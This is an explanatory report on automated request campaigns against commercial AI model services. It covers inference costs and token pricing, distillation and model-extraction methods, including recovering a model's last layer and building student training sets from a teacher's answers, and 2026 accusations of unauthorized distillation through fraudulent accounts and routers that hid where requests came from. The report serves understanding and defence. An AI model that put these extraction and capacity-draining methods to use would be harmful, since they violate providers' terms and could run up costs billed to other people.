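# Automated request campaigns against AI model services: copying behaviour, building training data and using up computing capacity

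## What a request to an AI model costs and what the answer gives away

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to AI models that run on computers they control. A customer sends text and gets text back, but the model itself, a very large file of numerical weights, stays on the provider's machines. People usually use a model through a chat window, while programs use an API, an interface that accepts requests from software. A program can send as many requests as its account allows and save every answer. An automated request campaign does this deliberately and in bulk. Its operator may want the answers, or may only want to use up the provider's computing capacity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three campaigns, which the company attributed to competitors, totalled more than 16 million exchanges, each made up of one request and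 the model's answer.

### How a provider's machines handle a request

Software first splits the customer's text, the prompt, into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Models process and generate text in tokens, and providers bill by the token. The server then runs the trained model on the tokens to produce an answer. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training, which sets the model's weights beforehand.

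Inference has two phases. In prefill, the server passes all the prompt's tokens through the model together. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and the server stores them in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a complete pass through the model, so a 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 passes, whereas a 1,000-token prompt can go through in one. For each decode pass, the server has to fetch the weights and the whole cache from memory again. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) therefore treats prefill as limited by the speed of calculation and decode as limited by the speed of memory.

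If a provider ran those passes for one customer at a time, its GPUs, the processors that do the work, would spend most of their time waiting for memory. Servers therefore combine many customers' requests into a batch. Under continuous batching, the usual method, a finished request leaves the batch after any pass and a waiting one takes its place. The whole batch shares one loading of the weights, but each request needs its own cache. Ramani and Tantawi write the time for one pass as α + Xδ, where α is a fixed overhead that includes loading the weights, X is the number of requests in the batch, and δ is the time each request adds. A fuller batch spreads α over more customers but makes every pass a little slower for all of them.

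Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The rack takes about 0.87 milliseconds to fetch the weights once, so a 1,000-token answer requires 868 milliseconds of fetching, whether the rack is serving one customer or several hundred. If 100 customers each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the prompts take about 100 milliseconds of calculation and the answers about 918 milliseconds of memory traffic. Output is one ninth of the tokens but takes roughly nine tenths of the time. Real racks fall short of these theoretical speeds, more so on memory than on calculation, which increases output's share of the time. Providers recover some of this time by filling the batch and by calculating one batch's prompts while another batch waits on memory. In this example, larger batches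 stop helping at about 870 customers per rack, or about 130 if the prompts grow to 25,000 tokens.

Long answers cost more than their length suggests, because the cache grows with every token and the server rereads all of it each time. For a prompt of n tokens that goes through in one pass and an answer of m tokens, Ramani and Tantawi's model gives the total work as

β(n + m) + γ(n + mn + m(m + 1)/2),

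where β is the calculation time per token and γ the time needed to access one token's entry in the cache. Take a prompt of 8,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000, and then swap the two lengths. The β term stays the same, while the γ term becomes 4.7 times as large.

The cache also takes up GPU memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a request of 32,000 tokens holds about 4 gigabytes, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026). *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of about 500 kilobytes per token for the largest model of the same family, which comes to about 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. A request holds its memory until the model has written the last token, so long answers hold it longest. When memory runs short, the server has to admit fewer requests or interrupt running ones. A flood of long requests can therefore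 crowd out other customers while the chips still have computing power to spare.

The industry as a whole has little spare computing capacity if Epoch AI is right that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

### What the customer pays

Developers who use an API generally pay by the token. The rates below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of the start of December 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September.

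| Model | Input | Repeated input, from cache | Output | Output, batch mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $25 |

*US dollars per million tokens.*

On all three models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The hardware makes output more expensive, but the exact ratio is a commercial choice. OpenAI charges four times as much for output as for input on its older GPT-4.1 and eight times as much on GPT-5. For long prompts, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by half, whereas Anthropic bills a prompt of 900,000 tokens at the same rate per token as one of 9,000 on most of its recent models. In Anthropic's worked example, a coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output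 tokens, so output is under a quarter of the tokens but 60% of the token bill.

Two discounts suit an operator who collects answers in bulk. Batch mode halves the price for customers who can wait for their answers, and such an operator has nobody waiting for a reply. Caching lowers the price when many requests open with the same text, as they do when an operator repeats the same instructions thousands of times. The provider keeps the results of the first prefill and charges far less to reuse them, a fortieth of the normal input price on Fable 5.2.

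Before answering, many current models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work towards an answer. Providers now usually hide or summarise the trace, but they still charge for it. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning, so the customer pays for about seven tokens for every one received. On a hard problem the trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the customer has set an output limit, the trace may use all of it, and OpenAI warns that the customer can then be charged without getting a visible answer. Anthropic bills in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the most a customer can get under any setting is a summary written by a different model.

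Other customers pay a flat subscription. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same model at a per-token price for developers and in monthly plans for individuals and organisations. Under a flat plan, the provider bears the cost of each additional request until the subscriber reaches a usage limit. Limits can be specific to a model. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026) reports that Max plan subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the earlier Fable 5, while those on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits at API rates. With free access, the provider bears the entire cost, and only its usage limits restrict consumption. Who pays for a campaign therefore depends on how its operator gets access. The operator pays for its own API account, the provider subsidises heavy use of a flat-rate or free account, and the owner of a stolen API key is billed for its use.

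### What the answer contains

An answer is a sample of the model's behaviour that anyone can store. Stored with its prompt, it can serve as a training example for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example requests paired with the answers it should give. When another model wrote the answers, this is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

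*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) states the student's training objective in general form. The operator gathers pairs (q, x) of queries and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(θ; q, x) over all the pairs. In supervised fine-tuning the loss is typically −log p(x | q), where p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer, so training raises that probability. The procedure does not require the teacher's weights, its training data or its owner's consent.

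Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic notes in the same post in which it accuses competitors of misusing the method. The disputed practice is unauthorized distillation, which breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner. Providers also call it illicit or adversarial distillation. Security researchers use an older and broader term, model extraction, for reproducing a model's behaviour, or part of its internals, from its answers alone. Extraction doesn't require a student model, because an outsider can calculate the weights directly if the target model is simple enough.

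How much a model can learn from another model's answers depends on how much of the working they show. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) had one open model, Qwen3-14B, answer 10,000 prompts and trained a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the results. The student solved 67.8% of the problems in a mathematics test when the teacher's answers included the steps, and 31.4% when Jiang cut them to the final result. Removing the steps did not lower its programming scores, presumably because a finished program already contains most of the working. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the experiment tested only steps in the visible answer, not a hidden reasoning trace. The result still gives providers a reason to withhold reasoning traces, even from customers who pay for them, because a student could learn from them.

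Early research on copying models used outputs that carried more information than plain text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who had access to both models, trained small networks to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible label. These probabilities carry more information than the winning label alone. A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, showed that outsiders could copy simple models on commercial services by querying them. Where a service returned exact confidence scores, they could recover some models by solving equations, and d + 1 answers are enough for a basic logistic regression with d inputs. In 2020, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues extended extraction to language models and showed that even queries made of random words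 could yield a usable copy of a model built on Google's BERT. In 2023, a Stanford group made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, for less than 500 dollars in API fees. The group trained the small model on the plain text of the answers, as with any other text, instead of solving for the OpenAI model's weights.

### One thousand requests, three uses

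Automated requests can be used to copy a model's behaviour, build a data set or use up capacity, and the requests may be identical whatever the purpose. If a program sends 1,000 programming exercises of 500 tokens each to Claude Opus 5.5, and each answer takes 1,500 tokens including hidden reasoning, the total cost is $32 at list price, of which $30 is for output, or $16 in batch mode.

An operator who wants to copy the teacher trains a student on all 1,000 pairs, then tests whether the student handles new exercises as the teacher would, with the same habits and perhaps the same mistakes. A thousand exercises of one type would transfer one skill at best. Diao and colleagues note that reproducing a model's general ability to follow instructions takes queries from many fields and a much larger budget, so they expect operators to target single valuable skills.

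Someone building a data set runs the programs that the model returns, discards those that fail and mixes the rest with material from people and other models. This operator isn't trying to imitate the model that answered. The requests could equally ask for new exercises instead of solutions. Anthropic reports that the campaigns it found collected some answers for direct training and others as tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success.

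If the purpose is to consume capacity, the sender can discard the answers, because the provider's machines have already had to generate 1.5 million tokens. This load is trivial for a large provider. A single rack of the kind Epoch AI studied could generate that much output from Kimi K2.6 in about four seconds, and a flood would have to be many thousands of times larger to have a noticeable effect. A small company that has built its service on another company's model is more exposed. If the 1,000 requests arrive through that service, the company owes the $32, and a million requests would bring the bill to $32,000. This kind of harm is called denial of wallet.

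The uses also overlap in practice, because a campaign meant only to collect answers occupies the same GPUs as one meant only to use up capacity. The provider can't see what a request is for. Jiang calls a distillation query indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Anthropic agrees that a typical prompt from the campaigns could look harmless by itself, but says the pattern becomes clear once variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

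## How collected answers become a training set

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers takes five steps. The operator chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them, trains the student on what remains, and tests it. Academic groups have described these steps in more detail than is known about any disclosed campaign, because they work with teachers whose weights are public and can repeat a step while changing one thing.

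### Choosing prompts and keeping answers

For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 such experiments. In each one, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same small model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on it, and averaged the resulting model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

Prompts can come from people, who post questions on forums and set contest problems, or from a model, which can invent questions or derive them from existing documents. Neither was better in general, but individual sources differed widely. The best of 27 sources of programming questions produced a student that scored 17.2 points higher on average than the worst. Mixing more sources did not help. Students trained on the two best programming sources averaged 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for those trained on a mix of sixteen. Within a source, keeping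 the harder questions helped. The group had a cheap model either rate each question's difficulty or answer it, then kept the questions with high ratings or long answers. In mathematics and programming, the better of these filters added 4 to 6 points over a random selection.

An operator who runs short of good questions can send each one several times. About 2,000 science questions with 16 answers each trained the student model at least as well as a full set with one answer each. Removing duplicate questions made no consistent difference.

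Most pipelines then check the answers. *HEAL* (2026) describes the usual rule, rejection sampling, which keeps a question, its reasoning and its answer only if the answer passes a verification function. This function may compare a mathematical answer with a known result or run tests on code. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) also discards answers that are longer than 16,000 tokens or in the wrong format, and uses the student's own pass rate to find the questions it still gets wrong. However, Guha and colleagues found that checking answers did not help enough to justify discarding examples. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter separately and trained students on 31,600 of the answers that remained. In mathematics, the students averaged 40.0% when a GPT model had verified the answers and 41.6% when the group had discarded answers at random. This may be because an answer with a wrong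 result can still contain many correct steps.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests, yet Guha and colleagues trained better students on QwQ-32B's answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) rejected QwQ-32B as the teacher for a different set of 1,373 questions. With four attempts per question, QwQ-32B solved 79.3% at least once, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.9% and got stuck in repetition less often. *Beyond Scaling Law* therefore recommends collecting one answer per question from each candidate, training the student briefly on each set, and choosing the teacher whose student scores best.

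### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. Since a model writes one token at a time, the loss for a prompt q and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … is a sum:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is now the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the teacher's answer. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3, so most of the correction comes from places where the student would have written something else. The software usually leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, since the student has to learn to answer prompts, not to write them.

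*HEAL* splits the sum into one part for the reasoning and one for the final answer. If the reasoning takes 900 tokens and the answer 100, nine tenths of the terms come from the reasoning, and training a student on answers alone leaves them out.

Plain text also leaves out the probabilities that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained on. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them for GPT-4. The answer shows only the one it picked, which amounts to 17 bits of information at most. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to everything else, and the answer contains "so". The training step pushes the student towards 100% for "so" and away from "therefore", although the teacher would have written "therefore" almost a third of the time. With the full probabilities, the operator could set the targets at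 60, 30 and 10% directly and replace the loss at each position with

−Σᵥ P(v) log p(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary and P is the teacher's probability.

The loss computed from text and the loss computed from the teacher's probabilities have the same average if the operator samples many answers from the teacher's distribution, so text can replace the probabilities, but this takes more requests. It stops working when the service always returns the most probable token, a setting engineers call temperature 0. A less probable token such as "therefore" then never appears, however often the operator repeats the prompt.

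Few commercial services give full probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compares current interfaces and lists GPT-4 and Gemini as returning the 20 most probable tokens with their probabilities, Microsoft's Azure service as returning five, and GPT-5 and Claude as returning none.

### From 1,000 prompts to a training file

In the earlier example of 1,000 programming exercises of 500 tokens each, suppose 30 are repeats and 20 also appear in the tests the operator will use later. The operator must remove both groups, the second because a student model will score too well on test questions it has trained on. The operator then requests four answers to each of the remaining 950 exercises. Of the 1,500 output tokens in each answer, suppose 900 are hidden reasoning and 600 are visible.

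A program then runs every answer against the tests for its exercise. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the better teacher produced at least one passing answer for about 92% of the exercises. If the rate here is also 92%, 874 exercises remain, and the operator keeps one passing answer for each.

| Stage | Items | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
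| Exercises gathered | 1,000 | 500,000 | none yet |
| After removing repeats and test questions | 950 | 475,000 | none yet |
| Four answers to each | 3,800 | 1,900,000 | 5,700,000 billed, 2,280,000 visible |
| One passing answer kept | 874 | 437,000 | 524,400 |

The finished file has 961,400 tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes. Each line holds one exercise and its answer. The training software adds a token to mark the end of the answer and excludes the prompt from the loss, so the student is trained on 524,400 tokens, 9% of the output tokens billed. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, the bill is about $122, or 14 cents per example kept. In batch mode, it is $61, or 7 cents per example. If the operator kept every answer, as Guha and colleagues did, the file would have 4.2 million tokens for the same money.

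Researchers train on sets this small. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists three well-known ones: s1, with 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini; s1.1, with 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1; and LIMO, with 817 examples. An operator who wants a correct answer to every question can retry the ones the teacher model failed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* did this in five rounds, with up to 64 attempts per question in the last round, and ended with correct answers to 1,363 of its 1,373 questions.

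One pass through a file of 874 examples, at 32 examples per update, takes 28 updates. The operator then tests the student on questions that are not in the file. Guha and colleagues also set aside several tests until they had made all their choices, because picking the variant with the best test score out of many partly selects for luck.

### Grading, setting tasks and cleaning data

A teacher model can also improve a student model that never imitates its answers. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the student's own attempts at a task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For code, the grader can be a set of tests. Essays and advice can't be checked by running tests, so the operator can send the student's answer to a stronger model with a rubric of criteria and use the returned score as the reward. The training text then comes entirely from the student, and the teacher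 supplies only the scores. Anthropic says that one of the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, which it attributes to DeepSeek, used Claude this way.

The teacher model can also write the tasks. An exercise with a solution and working tests is more valuable to an operator than an answer, because the student model can attempt it hundreds of times and the tests will score each attempt without another request to the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, judge other models' outputs, and score and filter training data. It also says that Zhipu sent reasoning it had already collected back through Claude for cleaning. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu and says most were for this cleaning. If so, the number of exchanges in a campaign can far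 exceed the number of training examples it produces. Anthropic sees the requests but not the training runs, and it says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training pipeline.

Records of tool use are harder to obtain by other means. When a model works as a programming agent, it reads files, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A saved session records this sequence, which finished code on the internet seldom shows, and a student trained on it learns which action to take after each result. The operator first needs realistic sessions to put to the teacher. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of saving coding sessions that users had held with Xiaomi's MiMo models and replaying them through Claude, in more than 400,000 requests, to produce data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that Claude reconstructed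 the programming environments from the transcripts, turned long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and wrote both sides of some new ones.

### Recovering a model's internals

All these methods copy a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. Security researchers distinguish extraction attacks that seek accuracy, where the copy does as well as the original on some set of tasks, from those that seek fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every input. Recovering the weights would give perfect fidelity. Researchers had recovered weights only from small, simple networks until Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

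The researchers attacked the last layer, which multiplies the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W with l rows and h columns to produce one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. If they collect the scores for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n internal states. The rank of Q (the number of linearly independent columns) therefore can't exceed h, which is much smaller than l. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped rising at 2,048, the true value of h. Factoring Q also yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

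Commercial services did not return these scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The group could rebuild the full list of scores from many such requests. With OpenAI's permission, it recovered the last layer of two older models, ada for $4 with fewer than 20 million queries and babbage for $12 with fewer than 40 million. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it measured only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the results.

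The layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it would hold about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because those layers are not linear, and found no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

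Later research has refined the method but hasn't revealed much more of the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same kind of data can reveal whether a model passes its internal states through a narrower bottleneck. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) finds that rounding errors can expose the scores even when a service returns only the chosen token, as long as customers can still adjust token scores. Ordinary answers are far more useful than these methods to someone who wants a competing product.

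### Six ways to copy with 1,000 queries

How much a student model learns from 1,000 ordinary answers depends on the extraction method, the student and the test. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six published extraction methods under the same conditions, as well as ten defences. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, and each student started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; both are Meta models. Each method was allowed 1,000 queries and received only text answers, generated at temperature 0 and limited to 1,536 tokens each.

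Four of the methods took their prompts from a common pool. SeqKD simply trains the student to imitate the teacher's answers, using the loss given above. SODA starts from the SeqKD student, has it answer the same prompts, and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. LoRD also compares the teacher's answers with the student's, over repeated rounds. GAD trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the second model mistakes for the teacher's. Of the other two methods, Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into a template and keeps only the answer text that it can parse from the reply. QEDKS starts from three questions and adds 498 generated from templates and 499 follow-ups to earlier answers.

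Accuracy is the average over six public tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Liu and colleagues measured similarity by giving the teacher and student models 3,000 further prompts and comparing the replies with BERTScore, which uses a language model to score how alike two texts are. On the scale they used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score around 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

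| Method | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12% |
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56% |

Plain imitation did as well as any of the more elaborate methods. SODA's extra round of training added 0.02 points, and LoRD and GAD, which have the most complicated training, did worst. The small gaps between the top scores aren't meaningful, because with tests of this size each average has a standard error of about half a point, and plain imitation scored 58.3% in another of the group's experiments with the same two models and the same number of queries.

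The table also shows that ability and style can be copied separately. Model Leeching's student answered as many test questions correctly as the SeqKD student, but its replies hardly resembled the teacher's because it had trained on extracted answers without the surrounding text. The QEDKS student came closest to the teacher's style but scored two points lower on the tests. A provider who looks for copies by comparing wording could therefore miss a student that has copied only the teacher's ability.

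Liu and colleagues do not report what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored before training, so these scores do not show how much the students gained. The closest substitute is their SeqKD student trained on 100 queries, which scored 60.7%. At 32 examples per update, it had received about three small updates, so it can hardly have changed. If 60.7% is taken as the starting score, 1,000 queries of plain imitation added about 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and LoRD and GAD probably made the student worse.

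The choice of student may explain much of this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's own instruction training and belongs to the same family as its teacher, so the teacher's replies to everyday prompts could add little. In its work on defences, the group used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and a Qwen2.5-7B student without instruction training. With this pair, QEDKS reached 63.3% and plain imitation 57.6%, the reverse of their order with the Llama models. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the pair of models.

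### Why more queries did not steadily help

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the methods with the Llama models at 100 and 10,000 queries.

| Method | Accuracy at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Similarity at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.343, 0.337, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.344, 0.338, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.337, 0.073, −0.009 |
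| QEDKS | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.350, 0.349, 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by half a point for SODA and lowered it for the other three methods. The group attributes the differences to how each method obtains its queries and trains on the replies, but it did not test these causes separately. Its published settings suggest several possible causes.

Most of the prompts had little to do with the six tests. Ordinary chat requests make up 80% of the common pool, and fewer than 9% of its prompts come from the tests' training questions. A set of ten thousand queries therefore includes only about 875 that give practice in what the tests measure, including some 200 school mathematics problems. QEDKS doesn't use the pool, but if it builds its larger sets from the same three opening questions, many of the additional queries will resemble earlier ones.

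Model Leeching's decline seems to be damage from training the student on answers without the working. At 10,000 queries, the student is updated about 1,250 times, at ten times SeqKD's learning rate. At 1,000 queries, it was already seven points behind SeqKD in school mathematics, the only test that requires the student to write out a solution. The student that Jiang trained on final answers alone also ended up worse at mathematics than it had been before any distillation, apparently because it had learned to skip the steps.

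With SeqKD and SODA, the students' writing got worse while their test scores held. At 10,000 queries, 46% of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's replies were repeats, up from 12%, which suggests that many replies got stuck repeating themselves. Five of the six tests would not detect this because they are multiple-choice, and the software scores them by comparing the probabilities the student gives to the listed options, so the student writes nothing. SODA starts from the SeqKD student and probably inherits the problem. The group used the same training settings at every budget, so settings adjusted for 10,000 examples might have avoided it.

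More data does help under other conditions. Guha and colleagues found that scores rose as they enlarged their training sets from 316 examples to 31,600, and they then built a set of 1.2 million. Their questions were difficult and came from the same fields as the tests, and the answers were long worked solutions, so larger sets kept adding problems that the student model could not yet solve.

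## How the recorded copying campaigns were run

The largest training set in the academic experiments held 1.2 million examples. Companies that sell access to leading models say competitors have collected far more examples from their models. These companies published figures for about ten campaigns between February and September 2026. Almost all the public information comes from them and the US government, so this section records accusations, some better supported than others.

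### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google concluded that the sender, which it did not name, was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. It also says such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world, and that it saw none from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

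The same month, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of collecting answers from American models to train the next generation of its R1 chatbot. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The report gives no figures for the number of requests or accounts. OpenAI had been looking into DeepSeek since the previous year, when it and Microsoft opened an inquiry shortly after R1's release.

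On 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's campaign was the most varied. It used Claude for reasoning and grading, and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

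The White House joined the accusers on 23 April, when a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed mainly Chinese organisations for copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 10 June, Anthropic sent a letter about Alibaba, the technology group that develops the Qwen models, to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the planning a model does when it works through a task by itself (The Next Web, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*).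 In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

Three more disclosures followed in September. On the 8th, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report that accused seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured and said that the answers had gone into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

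OpenAI followed on 30 September by disclosing a campaign it had stopped in July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but could not tell whether all the activity was connected.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
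| Google, February | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Gemini's reasoning outside English |
| OpenAI, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Not given | Not given | Answers to train R1's successor |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
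| | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Included above | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Since late 2024 | "Millions" | Not given | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
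| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning, data cleaning, hacking skills |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for part of it | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 on those days, 15,000 by the end | Reasoning |

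Some of these campaigns obtained reasoning that the provider meant to hide. Anthropic reports this about Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and OpenAI reports it about the July campaign. OpenAI says the operators of that campaign got the reasoning through requests to the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

### Why the counts do not add up to a total

Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba overlap for the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June. Adding them gives 180 million exchanges but could count up to 28.8 million twice. If the traffic described in the June letter was spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million exchanges are in both figures, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million.

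On the same assumption, Alibaba's traffic averaged 640,000 exchanges a day until 5 June and about 2.3 million a day afterwards. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later identified earlier Alibaba traffic that it had missed in June. Anthropic hasn't published the daily figures that would show which happened.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, combines Anthropic's February and June disclosures into a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but its figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The difference is probably because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million, when the three parts add up to 16.55 million. SCSP also warns that the counts are lower bounds reported by the providers and that no outsider has verified them.

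The companies' account totals are also hard to add together, because the same account could be counted more than once. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The totals also cover periods of different lengths, which distorts comparisons. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months are almost twice DeepSeek's 12.1 million over two weeks. But DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

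An exchange also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of training data. A model working as a programming agent sends a new request for nearly every step it takes. If a typical session took 100 steps, 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million sessions, close to the size of the largest academic dataset. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges made up a task or how many the accused companies kept.

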